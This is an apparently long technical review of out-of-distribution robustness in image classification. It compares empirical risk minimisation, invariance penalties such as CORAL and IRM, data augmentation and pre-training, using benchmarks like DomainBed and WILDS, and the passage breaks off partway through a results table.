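# Pre-training and data augmentation versus invariance objectives for out-of-distribution robustness: what the empirical comparisons show

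## Training on some domains and testing on another

Out-of-distribution robustness is a machine learning model's ability to stay accurate on data that differ systematically from its training data. Textbook methods assume there is no such difference. The researcher shuffles one collection of examples, trains on most of it and tests on the rest. This assumption often fails in practice, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner, a conservation group puts its cameras in another forest, or a model trained on photographs has to label drawings. Researchers have responded with new training objectives, altered copies of the training images, and models first trained on a much larger and more general dataset. Since about 2020, many experiments have compared these approaches.

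In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to decide whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue. Half the patches do, so guessing scores 50%. The network scored 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, but 70.3% on patches from a hospital that had supplied no training data. A recent rerun in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gave 96.6% for the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% for two hospitals left out of training, so the size of the drop depends a lot on which hospital is new. The most likely cause is that laboratories stain tissue differently, and a network can come to rely on colours that are informative only at the training hospitals.

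A lower score on new data could also mean that the new images are harder to classify. Koh and colleagues checked for this where they had enough data. On a satellite-image task, a network trained on earlier years reached 32.3% accuracy on later years in the world region where it did worst. Including some of the later images in the training set raised that figure to 48.6%, so much of the loss came from the shift rather than from harder images.

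### Domains and ordinary training

A domain is a set of data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. Each domain has its own probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. Domain generalisation is the task of training on several source domains to do well on a target domain from which no data are available during training. In domain adaptation, by contrast, the learner may use unlabelled images from the target. Domain generalisation cannot be solved without some assumption about what the source and target domains have in common. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, stress that each method makes a different assumption and that nobody can test these assumptions in advance.

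The default method ignores domains altogether. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the n training examples from all source domains and looks for the predictor f with the smallest average error:

R(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over all n examples, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(xᵢ) is when the true label is yᵢ. The predictor is f(x) = w(φ(x)), where the backbone φ turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and the classifier w turns the features into a label. Minimising R favours any feature that helps to predict the label in the pooled data, even if its link to the label holds only in the training data and not at test time. Such a link is called a spurious correlation. For example, if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, using grass to identify cows lowers the error.

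### Three remedies

An invariance objective brings the domain labels into the training loss:

R(f) + λ · Ω(f; D₁, …, Dₘ)

Here D₁ to Dₘ are the data from the m source domains, the penalty Ω grows when features or predictors differ between those domains, and λ sets the weight of the penalty against ordinary error. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best linear classifier changes from one domain to the next. Researchers hope that whatever stays constant across the source hospitals will also hold at the next one. In the tumour data, this is an inference from three training hospitals.

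Data augmentation changes the training data rather than the objective. During training, the software alters each image in ways that keep its label correct, such as cropping it, mirroring it, or shifting or removing its colours. A network that receives tumour patches in many random tints gains little by relying on tint. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as "feature removal" for this reason, and add that it improves accuracy on a new domain if the practitioner is lucky enough to pick alterations that cancel the correlations that vary between domains. Mirroring a slide, for example, would not cancel a correlation with its stain, because it leaves the colours unchanged.

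With pre-training, training on the task starts from a backbone that has already learned from a large general dataset, most often ImageNet, whose standard training set holds 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The practitioner may then fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it on the task data. Linear probing takes less compute because it freezes the backbone and trains only a final linear layer on its features. According to *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024), fine-tuning the whole network typically gives better accuracy than linear probing on data like the training data. It may not do so on a new domain.

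Some pre-trained models can be used on a task without any training on that task's data, which is called zero-shot use. The one that comes up most often is CLIP, a model family from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. One network encodes the image and another encodes the text, both as vectors in the same space. In a batch of N pairs, training pulls the vectors of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the other N² − N possible pairings apart. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 (a 50-layer image network, still a common yardstick),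 which was trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP did much worse on specialised images, such as satellite pictures and images of lymph-node tumours.

Most experiments combine the remedies. DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's software testbed, fine-tunes a pre-trained ResNet-50 with random crops, flips and colour changes on all its natural-image datasets, whether the objective is plain ERM or includes a penalty. Such comparisons measure what an invariance objective adds to pre-training and augmentation, but not what it would achieve without them.

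### The recurring datasets

Most of the evidence comes from eleven image datasets. The first five in the table below belong to DomainBed and are still the usual test bed. For example, *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports results on these five, again with an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-50. The next three come from WILDS. Koh and colleagues assembled that benchmark because splits such as cartoons versus photographs are useful for clean experiments but do not generally resemble the shifts models encounter in deployment. The last three are test sets for models trained on ImageNet.

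| Dataset | Images | Domains or shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | Objects and animals | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches |
| VLCS | Photographs of common objects | Four older photograph collections |
| OfficeHome | Things found in offices and homes | Artwork, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photographs |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals | Four locations of camera traps (fixed cameras that heat or motion sets off) |
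| DomainNet | Common objects | Six styles, from photographs to quick line drawings |
| Camelyon17 | Lymph-node tissue, with or without tumour | Five hospitals |
| iWildCam | Wild animals, 182 label classes | 323 camera traps, with different ones for training and testing |
| FMoW | Satellite pictures of 62 kinds of building and land use | Later years; scored on the world region with the lowest accuracy |
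| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs of the ImageNet classes | A second collection that closely follows the original procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of the ImageNet classes | Drawings in place of photographs |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, cartoons and the like, for some ImageNet classes | Renditions in place of photographs |

The distribution shifts differ in kind as well as in size. A sketch looks unlike any image in a set of photographs, whereas an ImageNet-V2 picture could be mistaken for an ImageNet one.

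### Leaving one domain out

The standard test for the DomainBed datasets is leave-one-domain-out. On PACS, the experimenter trains on three of the four styles, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until each style has been the target. The dataset's score is the mean over targets. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reprints DomainBed results for ERM of 84.7% on art, 80.8% on cartoons, 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches, with a mean of 85.5%. The highest and lowest scores differ by almost 18 points. Photographs are probably the easiest target because the backbone had already trained on photographs, so they may not be a truly unseen domain.

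A harder problem is model selection, the rule for choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and checkpoints (the saved states of a network during training). Ordinarily one keeps back some data that resemble the test data and picks whichever model does best on them. In domain generalisation no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the available substitutes:

- Training-domain validation keeps back part of every source domain, pools these parts, and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on the pool.
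- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each source domain in turn, trains on the others, and chooses the settings with the best average on the held-out sources.
- Oracle selection chooses on data from the target domain. It breaks the rules of the task, and its use is to show how much better a perfect rule might do.

The model selection rule can change measured accuracy more than the training algorithm does. On TerraIncognita, ERM reached 47.2% target accuracy with training-domain validation, 46.2% with cross-validation and 52.7% with the oracle. The 5.5-point gap between the oracle and training-domain validation is larger than the 3.2-point gap between the best and worst of nine training algorithms on that dataset, all selected by training-domain validation. Tuning a new method on target data and the baseline on source data, without disclosing it, can therefore produce an apparent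 improvement through the difference in selection alone.

There is little evidence that cross-validation over whole domains helps, although it seems to resemble deployment more closely because it tests each candidate on a domain that the candidate has not trained on. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, used VLCS and OfficeHome to develop a selection rule of this kind, which takes the 16 best of 64 configurations by pooled validation and then chooses the one with the best and steadiest accuracy on held-out source domains. Zaveri then froze the rule and tested it on 14 target domains from two other datasets. It gained 0.097 percentage points over plain pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960, and did worse on nine of the 14 targets. The interval is too wide to exclude a small benefit or a small harm.

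The difficulty also arises with data other than photographs. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. Choosing checkpoints on source data recovered only 53% of the gain available to an oracle when the target was a new dataset, and 26% when it was a new position of the phone on the body. WILDS falls between these two approaches, selecting models on a separate shifted set, such as photographs from cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. WILDS and DomainBed therefore provide different amounts of help with model selection, so their scores are not directly comparable.

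### Effective robustness

Accuracy on the target does not by itself show that a method has made a model robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set, which comes from the same distribution as the training data, and 75% on the shifted one. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted data, but it was already more accurate on the standard test set, and its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for A.

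It is possible to correct for this because, on many shifts, models trained on the same data fall close to a straight line when their shifted accuracy is plotted against their standard accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) established this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% on FMoW. Where they varied hyperparameters, training time or the amount of training data, the models moved along the line.

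The line is straightest after a probit transformation of both accuracies. The probit Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution: it sends 50% to 0, 80% to 0.842 and 90% to 1.282, and it stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to win. With a slope a and an intercept b fitted to models trained from scratch without any special robustness method, the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy x is

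β(x) = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(x) + b)

and the effective robustness of a model f is whatever it achieves beyond that:

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(standard accuracy of f)

Taori and colleagues, who introduced the measure, fitted their line on the closely related logit scale; later work mostly uses the probit.

Suppose the fit gives a = 1 and b = −0.4. For model A, 0.842 − 0.4 = 0.442, which converts back to an expected shifted accuracy of 67.1%. A scores 75%, so its effective robustness is +7.9 points. For model B, 1.282 − 0.4 = 0.882, which converts to 81.1%. B scores 76%, so its effective robustness is −5.1 points, lower than A's even though B has the higher shifted accuracy.

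Researchers only partly understand why in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies fall near a line. Miller and colleagues prove that they do in a simple case where two classes form round Gaussian clouds in a high-dimensional space. The shift rescales the distance between the clouds' centres by a factor α and their spread by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. The probit accuracies of any linear classifier chosen independently of that direction then lie near a line of slope α/γ, and the deviation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Pre-training can break this independence, because the extra data may carry information about the direction of the shift, and the classifier can then lie above the line. But on FMoW, fine-tuned ImageNet models fell on the same line as models trained from scratch, so their effective robustness was about zero, even though they were more accurate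 both in and out of distribution. On iWildCam they followed a different line.

A model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. In one of the tests that Taori and colleagues ran on neighbouring video frames, networks trained to withstand adversarial examples (images with tiny alterations designed to cause errors) averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. Yet among ResNet-50 networks, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a method causes.

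The measure also requires a linear relationship between accuracy on the training domains and accuracy on new ones, which some datasets lack. Camelyon17 is the clearest example. Miller and colleagues found that among networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after they averaged each network over ten training runs. On this dataset, a difference of a few points between two methods may be due to chance alone.

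## Invariance objectives: what they penalise and when they fail

The invariance objectives compared with ERM differ mainly in what their penalty Ω measures. The CORAL and DANN penalties compare features across the source domains and ignore the labels. IRM and V-REx instead compare how well a single classifier fits each domain, which depends on the labels. As a result, CORAL and DANN can miss spurious correlations that IRM and V-REx penalise.

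### Matching the features: CORAL and DANN

CORAL needs only simple statistics. Let μⱼ be the mean of the features φ(x) in source domain j, and Cⱼ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Up to constant factors, the penalty is

Ω = Σ ( ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖² )

where the sum runs over all pairs of source domains i and j. At each training step, the software draws a batch of images from every domain, computes these statistics, and adjusts the backbone to reduce both the prediction error and the differences. Two domains can have the same means and covariances and still differ in other respects, which CORAL does not detect.

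DANN, short for domain-adversarial neural network, compares whole distributions. A second network g, the domain classifier, learns to tell from the features which domain an image came from, while the backbone learns features that make this harder:

min over φ and w, max over g: R(w∘φ) − λ · L(g∘φ)

Here w∘φ is the classifier w applied to the features, and L is the domain classifier's loss. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a zero-sum game between two networks. If training succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in every domain, so g can do no better than guess.

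Both methods assume that the features needed for the task are equally common in every domain. Suppose two hospitals treat similar patients and differ only in how they stain tissue. Removing the differences between the two hospitals' features then removes the effect of the stain and keeps the signs of a tumour. But if one hospital sees more advanced cases, the signs of a tumour also differ in frequency between the hospitals, and the penalty weakens them too.

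### Matching the predictor: IRM and V-REx

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, allow a feature to be more common in one domain than in another, but require its link to the label to stay the same. Let Rⱼ(f) be the average loss of a predictor f on source domain j. IRM looks for the backbone φ and classifier w that minimise

Σⱼ Rⱼ(w∘φ), subject to: w minimises the loss on these features in every source domain j

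Refitting the classifier on any single domain, while keeping the features fixed, would not achieve a lower loss there than w. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, images with the same features must therefore have the same average label in every domain where those features occur.

Checking the constraint is expensive, because every change to the backbone calls for a new optimisation in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes the classifier at the number 1, so that φ(x) is itself the prediction, and uses the penalty

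Ω = Σⱼ ( dRⱼ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1 )²

The derivative is zero when scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not lower the loss in domain j. This is a much weaker test than refitting a whole classifier.

V-REx, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises the variance of the losses across source domains:

Ω = Var( R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f) )

A predictor that uses grass to identify cows has a higher loss in domains where fewer cows stand on grass, so its loss varies across domains. The method assumes that a predictor free of spurious features would do equally well in every domain, which is true only if the domains are equally difficult.

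A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how these assumptions differ. In each domain, x₁ is a Gaussian variable with variance σ², y equals x₁ plus noise that also has variance σ², and x₂ equals y plus noise with variance 1. This makes x₁ a cause of y and x₂ an effect. The two source domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The weights from least squares on both variables change with the domain, from 0.09 for x₁ and 0.91 for x₂ in the first to 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Least squares on x₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. IRM does not penalise the rule y = x₁. CORAL and DANN penalise x₁ because its variance is twice as large in the second domain. V-REx also penalises the rule, because its mean squared error is 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second.

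### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is a synthetic dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They built it in three steps:

- An image gets the provisional label 0 if its digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
- The final label is the provisional one, flipped with probability 0.25. No method can therefore predict it from the digit with more than 75% accuracy.
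- The image is red or green according to the final label, with the colour flipped with probability 0.2 in one source domain, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test domain.

In the two source domains, colour alone predicts the label more accurately (80% and 90%) than the digit can, but in the test domain its accuracy is only 10%. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the source domains and averaged the results over ten runs.

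| Predictor | Accuracy on source domains | Accuracy on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM relied on colour and did far worse than chance at test time. IRM was almost 17 points less accurate than ERM on the source domains but almost 50 points more accurate on the test domain, where it scored about six points below a network trained without colour information.

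Some invariance objectives could not achieve this even in principle. The next table gives the value of each penalty when the only feature is the colour, the digit's provisional label, or x₁ from the regression problem.

| Objective | Colour | Digit | x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Zero | Zero | Positive |
| DANN | Zero | Zero | Positive |
| IRM | Positive | Zero | Zero |
| V-REx | Positive | Zero | Positive |

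About half of the images are red in every domain, so CORAL and DANN do not penalise colour. Only the link between colour and label changes across domains, and neither penalty includes the label. Colour also gives lower training error than the digit, so neither objective favours using the digit instead.

There are two reasons not to expect IRM's success to carry over to ordinary photographs. First, the labels were noisy. Without that noise, the digit would predict the label perfectly and ERM would have much less to gain from colour. Second, Arjovsky and colleagues point out that when people label images by looking at them, the link between image and label tends to be stable, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. They expected invariance to help more where the label comes from elsewhere, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

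The other reason is model selection. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that the original experiment chose IRM's hyperparameters partly by accuracy on the test domain, which makes the 66.9% an oracle result. They repeated the experiment 100 times with random hyperparameters and a squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but a model selected on source data would have done notably worse on the test domain than a predictor that always outputs zero.

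### When label frequencies differ

Feature matching runs into trouble as soon as a class is more common in one domain than in another. Suppose that half the images in domain 1 belong to some class, and 90% of those in domain 2. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions, because they depend only on the features. Let q be the share of images that a classifier assigns to the class. Its error in each domain is at least the gap between q and the true share, so

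error₁ + error₂ ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

A classifier that makes no errors in domain 1 can therefore reach at most 60% accuracy in domain 2. Arjovsky and colleagues use this example, in which ordinary training on domain 1 would have transferred without difficulty. (They put the ceiling at 20%, apparently a slip.)

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for every method that learns invariant features. According to *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), the bound implies that better alignment increases the combined error whenever label frequencies differ. Both papers deal with domain adaptation, where domain 2 is the target, but the inequality above also applies to two source domains, such as two camera traps that photograph different mixtures of animals.

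Equal label frequencies do not guarantee success either. In a one-dimensional example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is correct in both domains. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input matches the two distributions perfectly on the interval from 0 to 1, but label 1 is now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. At each point, every classifier is wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1.

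This example exposes a gap in the usual justification for feature matching, a bound that in simplified form reads

target error ≤ source error + distance between feature distributions + λ*

where λ* is the lowest combined error that any classifier could achieve on the two domains with the given features. (It is unrelated to the penalty weight λ.) Feature matching reduces the first two terms, and its users often treat λ* as a constant. In the example, the shift of the inputs raises λ* from 0 to 1. Labels from several source domains would expose such a reversal between those domains, but in domain generalisation there are no data to expose one between the sources and the target.

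The usual fix is to match features separately within each class. This handles different label frequencies, and it also penalises the use of colour in Colored MNIST, where 80% of images with label 1 are red in one source domain and 90% in the other. But it assumes that each class looks the same in every domain. If sevens made up a larger share of the images with label 1 in one domain than in another, the objective would penalise features that encode the shape of a seven. For problems with discrete inputs and noisy labels, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that when input frequencies vary between domains, matching within classes almost always rules out every informative set of features, even though the unaltered input already gives an invariant predictor.

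### Too few domains for IRM

IRM avoids these problems, but it may need many source domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which the label y is +1 or −1 and two groups of features depend on it. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c in every domain. The d spurious features are Gaussian with mean y·μⱼ in domain j, where μⱼ varies between domains. The network observes a mixture of the two groups. If the mixture is linear and there are infinitely many examples, IRM recovers the ideal invariant predictor when there are more than d source domains, but its best solution uses spurious features when there are d or fewer.

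The proof uses a combination of spurious features that looks invariant. For example, two spurious features with variance 1 might have means for y = +1 of (2, 1) in one source domain and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature's relationship to the label differs between the domains, but their sum has a mean of 3 in both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both and IRM does not penalise it. In a new domain with means (−1, −2), the sum predicts the wrong label. A third source domain with means (2, 2) would have revealed the problem, because the sum has a mean of 4 there. In general, each new domain removes one such combination, so with many spurious features a few domains leave most of them in place. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor built only from spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower source error than the ideal invariant predictor if the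 spurious signal is strong enough.

By this count Colored MNIST is an easy case, with two source domains and one spurious feature. PACS is harder, because it offers only three source domains at a time and paintings surely differ from photographs in more than two ways. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a similar theorem, in which the number of domains needed grows with the number of parameters in the representation. They called it pessimistic, since two domains were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues partly support this view by proving that if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the data distribution varies smoothly enough (analytically) with some underlying parameter, then almost any two source domains determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family of domains. If the dependence is merely continuous, even infinitely many source domains may not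 be enough.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear mixtures is more damaging to IRM. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features within a chosen radius of the source domains and all features elsewhere. With 100 spurious features and a suitable radius, fewer than four in a million training examples fall outside it. The IRMv1 penalty is then close to zero, and no realistic dataset would reveal the flaw. On a domain far enough from all the sources, the predictor almost always makes the same predictions as ERM, and if the spurious correlations are reversed there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The same argument applies to V-REx and other successors of IRM. It shows that such a predictor exists and can score well on the objective, but not that gradient descent would find it.

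### A penalty that the wrong predictor can satisfy

IRMv1 has another weakness, which adding domains does not necessarily fix. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two signals, digit and colour, each equal to +1 or −1. The digit signal differs from the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour signal differs from it 20% of the time in one source domain, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test domain.

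Let a be the size of the prediction when digit and colour agree, and b its size when they disagree, with the sign of the digit in both cases. With a squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in both source domains when

0.74a² + 0.26b² = 0.70a + 0.10b
0.70a² + 0.30b² = 0.65a + 0.15b

The two equations describe ellipses that cross at four points. One is a = b = 0, the predictor that always outputs zero. Another is a = b = 0.8, the ideal invariant predictor, which ignores colour. The other two are a = 0.956, b = 0.294 and the same pair with the values exchanged. The predictor with a = 0.956 is too confident when the signals agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These two errors cancel when a single factor scales all the predictions, so the derivative with respect to that factor is zero.

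With a large penalty weight, IRMv1 selects this predictor because it has the lowest source loss of the four. The predictor's loss rises from 0.15 and 0.17 on the source domains to 0.38 on the test domain. ERM's loss rises from 0.15 and 0.16 to 0.28, and the ideal predictor's stays at 0.18. Extra source domains make no difference as long as the colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each of them. The harm in this example is only to confidence, because all three predictors choose the label that the digit indicates and so are 90% accurate on the test domain.

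IRMv1 did less badly in actual networks than the equations suggest. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a Colored MNIST with these percentages, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so IRMv1 lost the advantage it had on the original dataset. It did worse than ERM only when they used an architecture that processes colour and shape separately.

Even the full version of IRM can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains in which one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere and another has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by domain between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the source domains, IRM selects the second predictor. In the worst new domains, that predictor's loss approaches 0.50, the same as always predicting zero.

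With finite samples, every estimated correlation is slightly off, so an exact invariance constraint may rule out everything except the zero predictor. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports the opposite error for IRMv1, whose penalty can be close to zero when there are too few examples per domain, even if the predictor still depends on spurious features. IRM is most needed when the spurious correlation is strong, but Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that its performance can fall sharply in that case.

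Researchers have proposed several fixes. Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring the classifier to be only nearly optimal in each domain, though they leave open how to do this in practice. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* replaces the penalty with a game in which each source domain has its own classifier and the prediction combines them all. The goal of training is to reach a point where no classifier can lower its own domain's loss by changing alone. In the paper's experiments, accuracy was similar to or better than IRM's and varied much less. These changes make the objective easier to optimise or less sensitive to noise, but they do not supply the missing domains.

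### Invariance that fails to reach the target

All these penalties use source data only, so a network can satisfy them and still produce different features in the target domain. To find out how often this happens, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide a network's failures into four kinds:

- The network does badly even on the source domains, for example because the penalty was too strong for it to learn anything useful.
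- A new classifier, fitted to the network's features with labelled target images, also does badly. The features then lack the information needed in the target domain.
- A new classifier does well on the target alone, but no single classifier does well on source and target together. The classes are separable in each domain, but in incompatible ways.
- A good common classifier exists, but training on the source domains did not find it.

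They also measure invariance directly, by training a classifier to identify the domain from the features. Several of these measurements need labelled target data, so they can be used only to diagnose a method after training.

Different datasets showed different failures. On Colored MNIST, most algorithms made the source domains indistinguishable from one another, but the test domain could still be told apart from them. On Camelyon17, the tumour data, invariance extended to the unseen hospital, but as it did, that hospital's features became less useful for finding tumours. The Camelyon17 result needs confirmation on other data, since accuracy at the new hospital varies so widely between networks. If it holds, a stronger or better-designed penalty would not help there, because the invariance itself makes the features less useful.

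Galstyan and colleagues conclude that invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. They propose keeping a rich set of features fixed and adjusting only the classifier, and they report that this significantly improved generalisation even with the most basic algorithms.

### More domains, fewer shared features

Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem suggests collecting as many source domains as possible. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument against doing so for objectives that match features within each class for every pair of domains. The number of pairs grows quickly, from three with three source domains to 45 with ten. Colour may help to recognise an animal in photographs and paintings, for instance, but a pencil sketch has no colour, so adding sketches to the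 sources forces the network to discard it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the features are exactly invariant within each class, adding domains can never increase the information the features carry about the label. That information could stay the same, so experiments are needed to show whether it falls in practice.

Their experiment used digits with varying colours and rotations, and increased the number of source domains while keeping the total number of training images fixed. With a CORAL penalty of weight 1, accuracy peaked at 71.96% and then fell by 2.58 points as domains were added. With a weight of 500, it peaked at 67.69% and fell by 7.91 points. The drop grew steadily at the weights in between, which suggests that the penalty causes much of it. Accuracy fell even with the weakest penalty, so some of the drop probably has another cause, such as having fewer images from each domain.

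The proposed remedy, MESSI, requires invariance only within subsets of domains. It adds six small expert networks to a pre-trained backbone, along with a router that sets how much each expert contributes to the prediction for each image. If the router sends cats from both photographs and paintings to one expert, the penalty aligns that expert's features for cats across those two domains, but not with sketches sent to other experts. In the digit experiment, MESSI peaked at 75.31% and fell by only 1.86 points.

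On PACS, with the same architecture throughout, the network scored 89.1% without any alignment, 87.1% with all domains aligned, and 87.0% with random subsets aligned. Aligning the subsets chosen by the router avoided this loss but brought no gain, at 89.0%. The score rose to 90.9% only with two further penalties, which make the router choose decisively and use all the experts. This full version took about 12 times as long to train as ERM on a ResNet-50.

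### Biomedical images: keeping the features that vary

Medical segmentation, the task of marking an organ or lesion in a scan, raises the same trade-off, and its shifts can be severe. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) evaluated ERM by Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted and true regions match exactly. ERM scored 83.0 on the prostate when only the hospital changed, but 24.6 on brain arteries when the type of scan changed. Diaz and colleagues also object that most invariance objectives need to know which domain each image belongs to, which clinical datasets rarely record.

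Their theoretical argument assumes that the stable features have the same relationship to the label in every domain. The raw image's relationship to the label varies, but the image always contains useful information that the stable features lack. So in any given domain, the best predictor using both has a lower error than the best predictor using stable features alone. This limits how well invariant methods can perform, but the comparison is with a predictor fitted to that domain. A predictor trained elsewhere has not learned how the raw image relates to the label in the new domain, so relying on the image could increase its error.

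The more persuasive evidence comes from experiments by Diaz and colleagues, who used features from anatomix, a network pre-trained on synthetic 3D images. These features change little with the scanner or type of scan. A segmentation model trained on them alone did no better than one trained on the raw images with extensive data augmentation. Simply giving the model both did not solve the problem, because it learned to rely on the raw image, which was more informative in the source domain.

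Diaz and colleagues' method, MaskGen, gives the model both the raw image and the stable features but hides randomly chosen input channels during training, so the model sometimes has to rely on the stable features alone. They prove that, under certain conditions on the training loss, a model trained this way cannot learn to ignore those features. They report strong gains across changes of scan type, hospital and disease severity, and results competitive with methods that retrain on unlabelled target images. MaskGen has no invariance penalty. Its stable features come from pre-training, and its random masking is closer to data augmentation.

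## Benchmarks of invariance objectives against standard training

Counterexamples show that an invariance objective can fail, but not how often it does. Measuring the failure rate requires comparing methods on many datasets, with the same network and the same amount of tuning for each method. Such comparisons were rare before 2020. New methods appeared every year, each tested with its own datasets, network and model selection rule, and any of these could explain a higher score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to remove these differences.

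### The design of DomainBed

The published version covers fourteen algorithms, one of which is ERM. Six others use invariance penalties: CORAL, DANN, IRM, V-REx, MMD (which matches features with a more general measure of distance than CORAL's) and C-DANN (which applies DANN within each class). The remaining seven take other approaches:

- Group DRO gives more weight to source domains with larger errors.
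- Mixup trains on blends of examples from different domains.
- MLDG uses meta-learning, which rehearses the move from some source domains to another during training.
- MTL and ARM give the classifier a summary of the domain along with the image.
- SagNet randomises the style of an image and keeps its content.
- RSC repeatedly discards the most active features, so that the network has to use others.

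Five of the seven datasets (PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet) contain natural images. The other two are synthetic. Rotated MNIST has six domains, with digits turned by 0 to 75 degrees. The version of Colored MNIST used has three domains, in which colour predicts the label correctly about 90%, 80% and 10% of the time.

For every algorithm and target, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, trained a network with each, and applied the three selection rules: training-domain validation, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation and the oracle. The search ranges were wide. For example, the penalty weight for IRM and V-REx could fall between 0.1 and 100,000. They repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, training 58,000 models in total.

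On the natural-image datasets, every algorithm used the same ImageNet pre-training and augmentation, so the scores measure only what an objective adds to them. No run compares an invariance penalty without pre-training to ERM with pre-training. Only the two MNIST datasets used a small network that started from random weights, without augmentation.

### The scores

The table gives mean accuracy over the seven datasets, in per cent, under each selection rule.

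| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Cross-validation over domains | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
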